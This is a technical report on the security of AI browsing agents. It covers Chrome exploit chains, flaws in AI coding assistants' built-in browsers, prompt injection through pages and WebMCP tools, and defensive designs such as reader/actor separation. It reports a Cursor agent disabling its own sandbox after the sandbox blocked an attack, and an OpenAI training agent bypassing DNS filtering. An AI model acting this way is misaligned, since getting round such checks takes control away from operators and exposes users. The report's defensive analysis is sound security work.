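Four of the six flaws let an attacker run code inside Chrome's sandbox, according to their published descriptions. *Google fixes first actively exploited Chrome zero-day of 2026* (Paganini, 2026) quotes the description of the February flaw, and *Google Patches First Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day of 2026* (OODA Loop, 2026) adds that attackers would need another flaw to escape the sandbox. *Google Releases Emergency Update to Patch Actively Exploited Chrome Zero-Day Vulnerability* (ThaiCERT, 2026)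 describes the June flaw in similar terms.

Google hasn't said whether the attackers had a second flaw. If they did, it may have been in Windows or another operating system, and Chrome's count wouldn't include it. We therefore can't infer the number of complete break-outs from the eight flaws.

An attacker who stays inside the sandbox can still read the data of the site whose process they control, though in a browser with an empty profile that data is little more than the page itself.

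### A complete chain

In October 2026, Anthropic reported that an internal Claude model had linked several Chrome flaws into one full attack (Kumari, *Unreleased Claude model found attack chains in Chrome, Safari*). The attack began when a page loaded, needed no click, and opened the Calculator app on a Mac, which a page's code should never be able to do.

Mynavi News' *Anthropicの未公開AI、複数の脆弱性を組み合わせた攻撃コードを開発* (2026) lists four flaws that an unreleased Anthropic model combined to attack Chrome. The first corrupted V8's memory, and the second got past the V8 sandbox. The third revealed how Chrome's more privileged process arranges its memory, and the fourth, in a login feature, let the attacker's code run outside Chrome's sandbox. Chrome's layers worked as intended because each one required another flaw, but the model found all four.

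The flaws used in the chain were part of a larger set. Google assigned CVE numbers to 62 flaws from this work and had patched them by Chrome 156. Thirteen were sandbox escapes, and 21 could have let an attacker take over the process that displays a page.

Most of these details come from Anthropic itself. Google's release notes credit Anthropic's researchers and Claude with some of the fixes, which supports the Chrome results. Mynavi News says The Hacker News could not find a public record of the fix for a separate Android flaw in the report.

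Earlier in 2026, Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.6 a set of Firefox flaws and asked for working exploits. The model produced two after several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000. Anthropic concluded at the time that the model was much better at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Compared with the October report, this result suggests that the gap between finding and exploiting flaws is shrinking, but the two results don't measure a rate of progress because the October report used a different model on different browsers.

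If a page had used the Chrome exploit chain against a browser in an empty microVM, the attacker would have controlled the virtual machine until the operator destroyed it. The attacker would have needed another flaw to reach the host.

Anthropic's Safari exploit chain shows why the browser profile should also be empty. The chain disabled the same-origin policy from inside the browser, then read cookies and sent requests to sites where the user was logged in, without needing to reach the rest of the machine. It would have had no accounts to use in a browser with no logins.

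### How late the fixes arrive

Google fixed the February flaw within two days of the report and the November one in three. The two V8 flaws from September took 30 and 33 days, according to the dates in Help Net Security's article on the first and its *Google fixes yet another actively exploited Chrome zero-day (CVE-2026-87491)* (2026) on the second. Google hasn't said when attackers began to use either of the September flaws.

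Publishing a patch creates a different danger, because it shows attackers where the bug is and they can then exploit it on machines that haven't installed the patch (Xiao, Abbott and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*). Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) reports that Google's threat researchers found at least one criminal or state operation that no longer needs a person to turn a new patch into a working attack.

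Ordinary Chrome users get security fixes after an automatic update and a restart. Many desktop apps include their own copy of Chromium, so their users have to wait for the app's developers to update it. Hacktron, a security company, reports in *Security research & insights* that the chat app Discord was using Chrome 138, nine major versions behind, while Anthropic's Claude Desktop was using Chrome 146. Google released Chrome 147 to ordinary users on 7 April 2026, according to VPN Central's *Researcher says Claude Opus helped build a working Chrome exploit chain* (2026).

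Claude Desktop was therefore about one major version behind. Two apps on one date are too few to establish how far agent products usually lag, especially since Discord isn't an agent. But the lag can be long enough to matter, since Hacktron built a working attack on Discord's old copy in a week, with $2,283 in model fees and about 20 hours of human help.

Disposable machines can also run an outdated browser. An operator who starts each task from a saved machine gets the copy of Chrome that was in it when it was saved, with all its flaws. If the saved state includes a running browser, an update takes effect only after that browser restarts. The operator has to rebuild the saved machine after every security release, which in September 2026 meant twice within a week.

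### Agent products that loosened the browser's rules

The flaws described so far were mistakes in code meant to enforce a boundary. Some agent products deliberately relaxed the boundary so that the agent could do more.

Help Net Security's *Researchers broke the browsers built into VS Code, Cursor, Copilot, Codex* describes Forever Security's tests of the browsers inside five AI coding assistants. An ordinary browser prevents a web page from running commands on the computer, a local file from reading other files, and a page from choosing which address the address bar shows. The vendors had loosened their browsers so that the assistant could preview a developer's project or read an open tab, and each product no longer enforced one of these three rules.

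| Product | What Forever could do | Date of its report | Status on 29 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | Read the whole disk from a local file | 27 July | Not fixed |
| VS Code | Read the whole disk from a local file | 10 September | Not fixed |
| Claude Desktop | Read the whole disk from a local file | 23 July | Unclear |
| Cursor | Run a command from a web page, after one key press | 10 September | Fixed on 1 October |
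| GitHub Copilot | Show a false address | None before the fix | Fixed on 13 October |

The attacker could read the disk once the developer clicked a link to a file in a hostile project. The assistant itself offered the link. Codex did not restrict such files at all. VS Code and Claude Desktop restricted a page to its project folder, but not the background scripts that the page started. On Forever's test machine, the attack collected login keys and access tokens and sent them out.

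Microsoft and Anthropic declined Forever's reports because developers must first confirm that they trust a project folder. Gal Weizman, who wrote up the research, replied that an assistant is unusable without that confirmation, so everyone gives it. His objection is convincing because a developer who wants help with a stranger's project has no other option. Anthropic later accepted a matching report from another company, Noma Security.

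In *Eingebaute Browser in KI-Tools angreifbar*, Cornelißen (2026) found no fix in the VS Code and Codex release notes of 28 and 29 October. OpenAI never answered Forever, but it told The Register that it knew of the problem and was working on a fix. Cornelißen notes that Forever sells software for monitoring AI agents, so its report also serves as advertising, though he considers the technical details well documented.

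In the Cursor attack, Cursor's sandbox blocked the attacker's command, but the agent then switched the sandbox off and tried again, although nothing on the page had told it to. The attack depended on the model and didn't work every time, but an operator shouldn't rely on a sandbox that the agent has permission to disable.

The disk-reading attacks would have been nearly useless on a machine that held only the project, but developers usually run coding assistants on the computer where they keep their keys. The false address would have been equally dangerous on either machine if the user had typed a password into the page.

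Hacktron found a related weakness in ChatGPT Atlas, OpenAI's browser, in October 2025. Chrome's own settings and download pages can control the browser through an internal channel. Atlas also opened this channel to every page under chatgpt.com and openai.com, because OpenAI's agent needed it to open tabs and visit addresses. A flaw on any of those sites could give an outsider the same control, and Hacktron found such a flaw in OpenAI's discussion forum.

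Through the forum, Hacktron's script could see the address of every page the user opened. Many sites put a temporary code in the address when someone logs in through another service, and Hacktron used one to get into a GitHub account. OpenAI fixed the problem on the day of the report and paid Hacktron $5,000. Hacktron also tried to start programs on the computer and to make the agent send out the user's email, but failed at both.

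The attack did not corrupt memory, so Chrome's sandbox did not affect the outcome. Hacktron had already found a similar design in Perplexity's Comet, whose extension accepted commands from any perplexity.com address. In both browsers, the user's protection depended on the company's least secure website. A disposable browser without logins would have prevented the GitHub theft, because GitHub issues such a code only to logged-in users.

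Other attacks on agents don't require a browser bug. Trail of Bits' *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) attributes them to the lack of separation between the agent and the user's accounts.

### Containers, virtual machines and networks

Container escapes are a well-known type of flaw. In January 2024, the developers of runc, the program that starts containers for Docker, fixed one (CVE-2024-21626) that could give a malicious container access to the host's files. MicroVM software has had serious bugs too. In 2019, Amazon fixed a memory error in Firecracker (CVE-2019-18960) that code inside a virtual machine might have been able to exploit. Neither case involved an agent's browser.

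The shared kernel is the larger concern for containers. Anthropic's October report included a Linux flaw that let an outsider run commands with full administrator rights on servers that accepted connections through Multipath TCP, which spreads one connection over several network routes. A browser doesn't normally accept such connections, so a web page probably couldn't have used this flaw directly. But a container offers little protection against a bug this severe in the host's kernel. gVisor or a microVM would probably have kept a similar attack from reaching the host.

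Linux's developers have fixed the flaw, but Mynavi News reports that Linux distributors are at different stages of passing on the fix. An operator therefore has to track patches for the kernel as well as for Chrome.

The clearest recent failure of an outer layer was a flaw in Docker Sandboxes that could leak access keys without any code escaping. The product runs coding agents in microVMs and keeps their keys outside, in a proxy that adds the right key to each request. Browser Use protects its keys in much the same way. PCQuest's *AI API keys at risk* (2026) reports that Peyton Kennedy of the security company Endor Labs found the flaw in how the proxy checked where keys were going. If someone changed a third-party "agent kit" that a developer had already approved, the proxy could send a key to a new destination without new approval.

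The flaw affected connections to 13 services, including OpenAI, Anthropic and GitHub. Kennedy demonstrated it with a test key, and Docker released a fix on 30 November 2026. Destroying the microVM afterwards would not have protected the key, because the host would already have sent it out. A key that expired after the task or had a low spending limit would have been much less useful to a thief.

Network rules can also fail because of other software on the machine. Infosecurity Magazine's *Flaws in Popular IDE Extensions Allow Data Exfiltration* describes flaws that OX Security found in extensions for VS Code. One extension, Live Server, has had more than 72 million downloads and runs a web server on the developer's computer to preview pages. While it was running, an attacker could take files from the computer if the developer opened a malicious link. OX Security reported in February 2026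 that the flaw was still unpatched. Microsoft had fixed a similar flaw in its own preview extension in September 2025.

A firewall outside the virtual machine can't block this attack's first step, because the request from the page to the local server never leaves the machine. The safest remedy is to run only the browser in a new virtual machine, so that the page has no preview server to contact and no project files are at risk.

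Agents themselves also got past network limits in 2026. For example, the Press Trust of India reported in September that an agent in an OpenAI training run had bypassed DNS filtering and queried an outside chatbot.

### Flaws found and attacks made

The number of flaws a company fixes is a poor measure of how dangerous its product is. Google fixed 12 Chrome flaws on 3 September 2026 and 230 five days later, but Chrome did not become many times more dangerous that week. A large count can mean that more people or more AI models were looking for flaws, and each fix makes the browser safer for those who install it.

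Counts of exploited flaws are closer to what an operator wants to know, but they leave out undetected attacks and treat a flaw used on one person the same as a flaw used on a million. To calculate the risk per page, an operator would need to know how many pages carried an exploit and how many of those an agent was likely to open. Google publishes neither figure with its warnings.

There is even less evidence of attacks on agents. Google's notices don't identify any victims of the eight Chrome flaws, so some could have been agents. Forever, Hacktron and Kennedy demonstrated their attacks on their own test systems or accounts. PCQuest reports no confirmed widespread use of the Docker flaw. ITPro's *Flaws in some of the most popular AI coding tools* reports no sign that anyone had exploited a flaw that let hostile projects make six coding assistants write files outside their folder.

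Agents may have escaped attackers' attention so far because people's browsers are more numerous and hold more worth stealing. But operators may also be missing attacks. Destroying a machine after each task erases the traces of a break-in, so an operator who wants to detect break-ins has to record network traffic outside the machine.

An attack in November 2026 could have reached any agent that ran scripts. Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026) describes how an attacker added malicious code to 188 script files from Optimizely, whose customers use its scripts to test different versions of their pages. The files belonged to 178 organisations, including the BBC, CNN, Zoom, GitLab and HSBC. The code collected cookies and screenshots, copied payment card numbers, and replaced cryptocurrency addresses with the attacker's own.

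It also sent visitors with older iPhones and iPads to pages that tried to exploit versions of Apple's software from 2018 to 2023. Those exploits would not have worked on an up-to-date Chrome in a data centre. The thefts did not require a browser flaw, because the sites had loaded the script themselves.

An agent that only read the news on one of these sites, in a disposable browser without logins, would have lost almost nothing, because the cookies would have belonged to no account and the screenshots would have shown a public page. An agent making a payment would have been much less safe. The script could have copied the card number as the agent typed it, or the agent could have sent cryptocurrency to the wrong address.

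## Fetching first and running scripts only when needed

An agent can read most pages without running their scripts. Its software can therefore fetch each page first and open an isolated browser only if something important is missing. Several crawlers already work this way, mainly because fetching a page is faster and uses less computing power than loading it in a browser.

### When to open the browser

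Crawlee's *Adaptive Playwright crawler*, part of the manual for a crawler-building library, gives the most detailed rule for when to use a browser. The developer names an element the page should contain, such as the one holding the price. If the fetched HTML lacks that element, the crawler opens the page in a browser and waits for it to appear, for up to five seconds in the manual's example.

The crawler also learns from pages it has already crawled to predict which method each address needs, so it can skip fetches that would probably fail. It occasionally loads a page both ways and compares the extracted data to check the prediction. One example in the manual sets the chance of this check at 20%. The example in Crawlee's *AdaptivePlaywrightCrawler*, which covers an experimental JavaScript version, sets it at 10%.

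Apify's product listing *Modern Web Crawler* describes a simpler rule. The crawler fetches every page first and treats empty content as a sign that the page needs scripts. Apify claims that fetching is 10 to 20 times lighter than using the browser.

A third crawler, whose source code is on docs.rs, also tries a plain fetch first. If its operator sets up a browser but builds the program without browser support, the crawler logs a warning that it can't render JavaScript. An operator who never reads the log could mistake incomplete pages for complete ones.

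An agent's developer could use any of these tests:

| Test | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| The page has no text | The kettle page | The same page with a menu and footer |
| An expected element is missing | A known shop's page without its price | Gaps on pages the developer doesn't know |
| A model can't find the answer in the text | Gaps on unfamiliar pages | A false or outdated answer in the HTML |
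| A browser's result differs from the fetch | Values that a script changes | Pages outside the sample |

The empty-page test is the weakest for agents, because the incomplete pages that were common in Zhang's study would probably pass it. Asking a model whether the text answers the user's question suits agents better, because an agent has the question even if it has never visited the site.

An agent that has to click or type needs a different test, because a page may show all its text even though its buttons don't work. The extension by Fouquet and colleagues looks for broken elements using only the page as it loads with scripts off, so an agent could use it to decide when to start the browser. It can't recognise every broken button, because a developer may have built a button from a plain container that only a script makes clickable.

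Running a page's scripts in a browser won't fix every failed fetch. If the site has refused the request or the product no longer exists, the browser may just get the same refusal or error page more slowly. Crawlee lets developers supply a function that checks each result, but the default function accepts everything, including a bot-check page.

### How much time this saves

In the 2021 crawl by Fouquet and colleagues, the median page took 3,173 milliseconds to load with scripts on and 1,582 with scripts off. Suppose an agent has to read 1,000 pages that each take the median time, and 33% of them need scripts, since 67% of the pages in the crawl had a working main section without them. The total loading times are:

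scripts on every page: 1,000 × 3.173 = 3,173 seconds

scripts off first: (1,000 × 1.582) + (330 × 3.173) ≈ 2,629 seconds

Loading pages without scripts first takes 17% less time than running scripts on all 1,000 pages, and scripts run on only 330 of them. If more than half of the pages needed scripts, the extra loads would make this approach slower.

Prediction and double checks change the result:

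| Method | Loading time | Pages that run scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Scripts on every page | 3,173 seconds | 1,000 |
| Scripts off first, then on where needed | 2,629 seconds | 330 |
| The same, with a double check on 10% of the other pages | 2,842 seconds | 397 |
| Perfect prediction of which pages need scripts | 2,107 seconds | 330 |

An agent that only reads would need scripts less often. On 11.4% of pages, Zhang's plain fetch missed content that a browser obtained. If the agent needed scripts on the same share of pages, the total time would be about 1,944 seconds, a saving of 39%.

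These estimates are rough because they use medians. The total time for 1,000 real pages depends on the mean, which a few very slow pages can raise, and pages that need scripts may be slower than most. The crawl also measured time only up to the load event, so it left out anything scripts fetched later. A plain fetch would be faster than the scripts-off figure, which comes from a browser that still loaded styles and images.

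When a single page needs scripts, trying without them first increases the wait from 3.2 seconds to about 4.8. An agent that already knows a site is blank without scripts should go straight to the browser.

The approach also exposes the agent to less tracking. Fouquet and colleagues counted an average of 21.7 tracking requests per page with scripts on and 3.3 with scripts off. If the pages that need scripts send a typical number of tracking requests, the 1,000 pages would send about 10,500 instead of 21,700.

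### A hostile site can force the browser to open

Most of these tests examine HTML that the site's owner controls, so the owner can decide whether the browser opens. An attacker can get a script run by sending an empty shell like the kettle page's. A clean result from the first request also doesn't make the second one safe, because of cloaking.

Running scripts on only a third of pages helps against attacks that aren't aimed at agents. When an attacker added malicious code to Optimizely's script files in November 2026, for example, a plain fetch of an article on an affected news site would not have run that code. But an attacker who expects agents can make sure that the browser opens every time, so running scripts on a third of the pages doesn't reduce the risk to a third.

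The browser therefore has to be safe against the most malicious page on the web, even if the agent rarely uses it. It needs to run in its own virtual machine, with Chrome's sandbox switched on, an empty profile and no route to private networks. Because a browser uses far more memory than a fetch, a site with thousands of empty pages could also run up the operator's costs. Limiting how many times the agent can open the browser for each site would prevent that.

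A hostile page might also include text saying that it only works in the user's own browser, with the user signed in. If the model can choose the browser profile, it may act on this text and give the page access to the user's accounts. It is safer for ordinary software to choose the profile, so that opening the browser turns scripts on but never adds a login.

### Separating the reader from the actor

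Many tasks need a login at some point, such as buying the kettle from the shop. The operator can divide these tasks between two agents. The first, the reader, opens untrusted pages without having any credentials. It passes on only structured data, which ordinary software checks before sending it to the second agent, the actor, which has the credentials and never sees the untrusted pages.

For the kettle, the reader might return this record:

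```json
{
  "price_in_cents": 4500,
  "in_stock": true,
  "buyer_rating": 4
}
```

The software accepts a whole number of cents up to 100,000, a true or false value, and a rating from 1 to 5. The seller's sentence about opening the user's mail doesn't fit any of these fields. Even if the reader obeys the sentence, it has no access to the mail and can't pass the sentence on. Untrusted-content masking restricts its quarantined model's answers in the same way. But here the reader also works in a separate browser, so code that takes over that browser doesn't reach the actor's logins.

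Vardanyan, who runs a company that makes a browser agent, argues for enforcing limits of this kind in code instead of relying on a model's judgement. He reasons that even a 1% vulnerability rate is too high for an agent with access to banking, email and company systems.

As with masking, a hostile page can still make the reader report a false value, such as a price of $45 when the kettle costs $70. The software can compare the record with a second source and check the total again at checkout, but it has no similar test for a rating based on fake reviews.

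Structured data can also carry a hidden message. The capacity of a record depends on how many different values it can take:

capacity in bits = log₂ (number of possible records)

The kettle record can take 100,000 × 2 × 5 = 1,000,000 values, or about 20 bits. That is too little for a useful instruction in English, but exactly enough for a six-digit security code. This matters most when data goes from the actor to the reader. If the actor has read the user's mail and can then send the reader a request of the same size, the request could contain a security code from the mail, and the reader could pass it to a website. The operator can prevent this by fixing the reader's task before the actor sees any private data.

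The reader can also leak anything in its instructions. If it is told to find a kettle for a named person at a given address, it can disclose the name and address to any page it opens, although it needs neither to look up a price.

Free text is harder to handle. If the user wants a summary of the reviews, the software can show the summary to the user without passing it to the actor. But an actor that answers email has to read what strangers wrote. Chrome for Developers (2026), Google's documentation for web developers, suggests marking such text as data by surrounding it with special characters or by encoding it in Base64, which makes it about 33% longer. A model can still misread the marks or follow instructions in the text after decoding it, and Google classes this as a defence that works only some of the time.

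Web addresses need particular care because they can contain private data or lead the actor to a hostile site. Having the reader choose from a list of approved shops is safer than letting it supply its own address.

The division also fails when the actor has to use a site that the reader was meant to shield it from. To buy the kettle, the actor must open the shop's checkout page, which may contain a seller's text or an outside company's script. The actor therefore still needs limits on which sites it can open and which actions it can take, and a purchase should require the user's confirmation.

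### How sites can make scripts unnecessary

Sites can reduce how often agents need a browser, most directly by sending finished HTML. Fouquet and colleagues mention Next.js and NuxtJS, which let developers who use popular browser-side frameworks build pages on the server. This puts the kettle's price in the HTML, but doesn't make menus or forms work without scripts. For those, developers can often use standard HTML, such as the `details` element, which opens and closes without a script.

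Site owners already have a reason to make their content readable without scripts, because many search engines and social media crawlers don't run scripts and may miss content that depends on them.

A site can also offer its pages as Markdown. Cloudflare's *Introducing Markdown for Agents* (2026) announced a feature that converts pages on request for sites that turn it on. The agent's software asks for Markdown by adding `Accept: text/markdown` to its request. Cloudflare then fetches the original HTML from the site's server, converts it and returns the Markdown, according to Search Engine Journal.

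Converting the original HTML to Markdown probably can't add what a script would have loaded, so the kettle page would still have no price. Few people's browsers ask for Markdown, so requesting it also gives the site another sign that the visitor is an agent. Google's John Mueller called serving Markdown to AI bots "a stupid idea" and questioned whether they can read its links properly. Markdown mainly makes pages shorter for the model, which is useful but does little for security.

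With an API, an interface that lets programs request data or actions directly, the agent needs neither a browser nor the page's code. The shop's server could return the kettle's price as a number. APIs work well with the division between reader and actor, because the data is already structured and a site can issue a key that permits only certain actions. They don't remove prompt injection, since an API that returns the seller's description also returns the injected sentence. An agent can also use an API only where a site offers one, so it can't rely on APIs for open-ended research.

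### Tools that run the page's own code

WebMCP, a proposed web standard, takes a different approach. A page describes its functions as tools, and an agent in the browser can call them instead of working out which buttons to click. The kettle shop might register this one:

```js
document.modelContext.registerTool({
  name: "add_to_cart",
  description: "Add a product to the cart",
  inputSchema: {
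    type: "object",
    properties: { quantity: { type: "integer" } }
  },
  execute: addToCart
});
```

The agent requests the page's tools from the browser, picks one and supplies the quantity. According to an unofficial guide, *WebMCP*, the browser then runs the shop's `addToCart` function inside the page, using the user's session. This should be more reliable than clicking, since pop-ups and redesigned buttons don't interfere.

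*WebMCP*, the Web Machine Learning Community Group's draft specification, defines the tools as JavaScript functions, so an agent also has to run the page's code to use them. Chrome for Developers (2026) describes a second version that adds labels to ordinary HTML forms. These forms may still work with scripts off, but the agent would have to fill them in as it would any other form.

WebMCP is also a poor fit for an empty, disposable browser. An agent has to visit a site to learn which tools it offers, and Google designed the system mainly for a browser on the user's computer with a person present, though headless use may be possible.

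WebMCP tools give attackers new places for prompt injection. *Privacy and security considerations for WebMCP* (Huang, 2025) gives the example of a weather tool whose name contains an instruction to hand over the user's location. A legitimate tool can also return a stranger's malicious comment. A tool's behavior may also not match its description, which is part of why the WebKit team, which develops Safari's engine, objected to the proposal. hidde.blog's *Agents and closing gaps with existing semantics* quotes the team citing the specification, which offers "no guarantee that a WebMCP tool's declared intent matches its actual behavior."

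Site owners can label a tool as read-only, having serious consequences, or returning untrusted content, according to Chrome for Developers (2026). These labels help if the owner is honest, but a hostile shop could label an order-placing tool as read-only, and an agent that trusted the label might not ask the user before using it. Google also recommends a critic model like Chrome's to check each tool call, but the critic has to judge the tool's name, which still comes from the site.

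By default, frames from other sites can't register tools. This stops an advert in such a frame from adding its own, but an advertising script that the shop loads directly probably can.

Supporters reply that agents already use websites, with the same dangers. W3C TAG's *Incubation* (2026) records discussions in which Dominic Farolino of Google argued that no interface inside a page can stop an agent from typing private data into the wrong site, and that the protection has to come from another layer. Matthew Atkinson, a reviewer, accepted much of this but replied that building the tools into browsers before anyone has solved these problems would make matters worse. Another reviewer, Marcos Cáceres, suggested that sites could link to a description of their API so that agents wouldn't have to operate the page.

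Farolino is right that prompt injection doesn't depend on WebMCP, but assumes the agent already runs the page's scripts. For an operator who would otherwise leave scripts off, an API is a safer way to get structured actions than WebMCP.

The W3C, which publishes web standards, had not finished its reviews when the group behind the draft met in August. W3C's *WebML CG Teleconference* (2026) records no verdict from the architecture or privacy reviewers and shows that the threat model was still a draft. Mozilla was following the proposal but had not taken a position. Chromium planned a public trial in Chrome 149 to 156 and estimated that the feature would ship in version 157.

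Companies adopted WebMCP without waiting for the reviews. Search Engine Journal's *WebMCP Connects AI Agents To Actions Inside Websites* reports that in August 2026 Shopify made ten tools available on every shop that uses its standard page system, Liquid. One of them takes the shopper to the checkout but doesn't complete the purchase. On 25 August, OpenAI added WebMCP support to the browser in ChatGPT's desktop app.

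ChatGPT asks for permission before it interacts with a site, and again before purchases, deletions and messages, according to Search Engine Journal's *OpenAI Adds WebMCP Site Tools To ChatGPT’s Browser*. It also reviews each tool call for safety, though OpenAI warns that these reviews don't make the site or its replies trustworthy.

Operators can also turn the tools off. In agent-browser, a program that lets agents control a browser, a switch makes compatible versions of Chrome return an empty list of tools. When tools are on, agent-browser marks everything the page supplies about them as untrusted, but its documentation warns that these marks are not a security boundary.

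### Settings for common tasks

The right settings depend mostly on whether the task needs a login and whether the agent has to act. The table assumes every browser runs in its own virtual machine, with Chrome's sandbox on and private networks blocked.

| Task | How the agent opens pages | Logins | What the agent may do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read an article or check a reference | Plain fetch, accepting only HTML and text | None | Return text to the user |
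| Research unfamiliar sites | Plain fetch, then a disposable browser if content is missing | None | Follow links, with a limit on browser openings per site |
| Compare prices | Plain fetch, then a disposable browser if the price is missing | None | Return numbers and choices from a fixed list |
| Examine a page's layout or pictures | Browser with scripts off, then on if the page looks incomplete | None | Take screenshots |
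| Fill in a public form | Disposable browser with scripts on | None | Use that site only, with WebMCP tools off |
| Buy a product | A reader compares prices as above, and an actor uses a separate browser with scripts on | The shop only, for the actor | Place one order below a set price, after the user confirms it |
| Answer email | The mail service's API, or a separate browser if it has none | The mail account only | Write drafts, and send them after the user approves |
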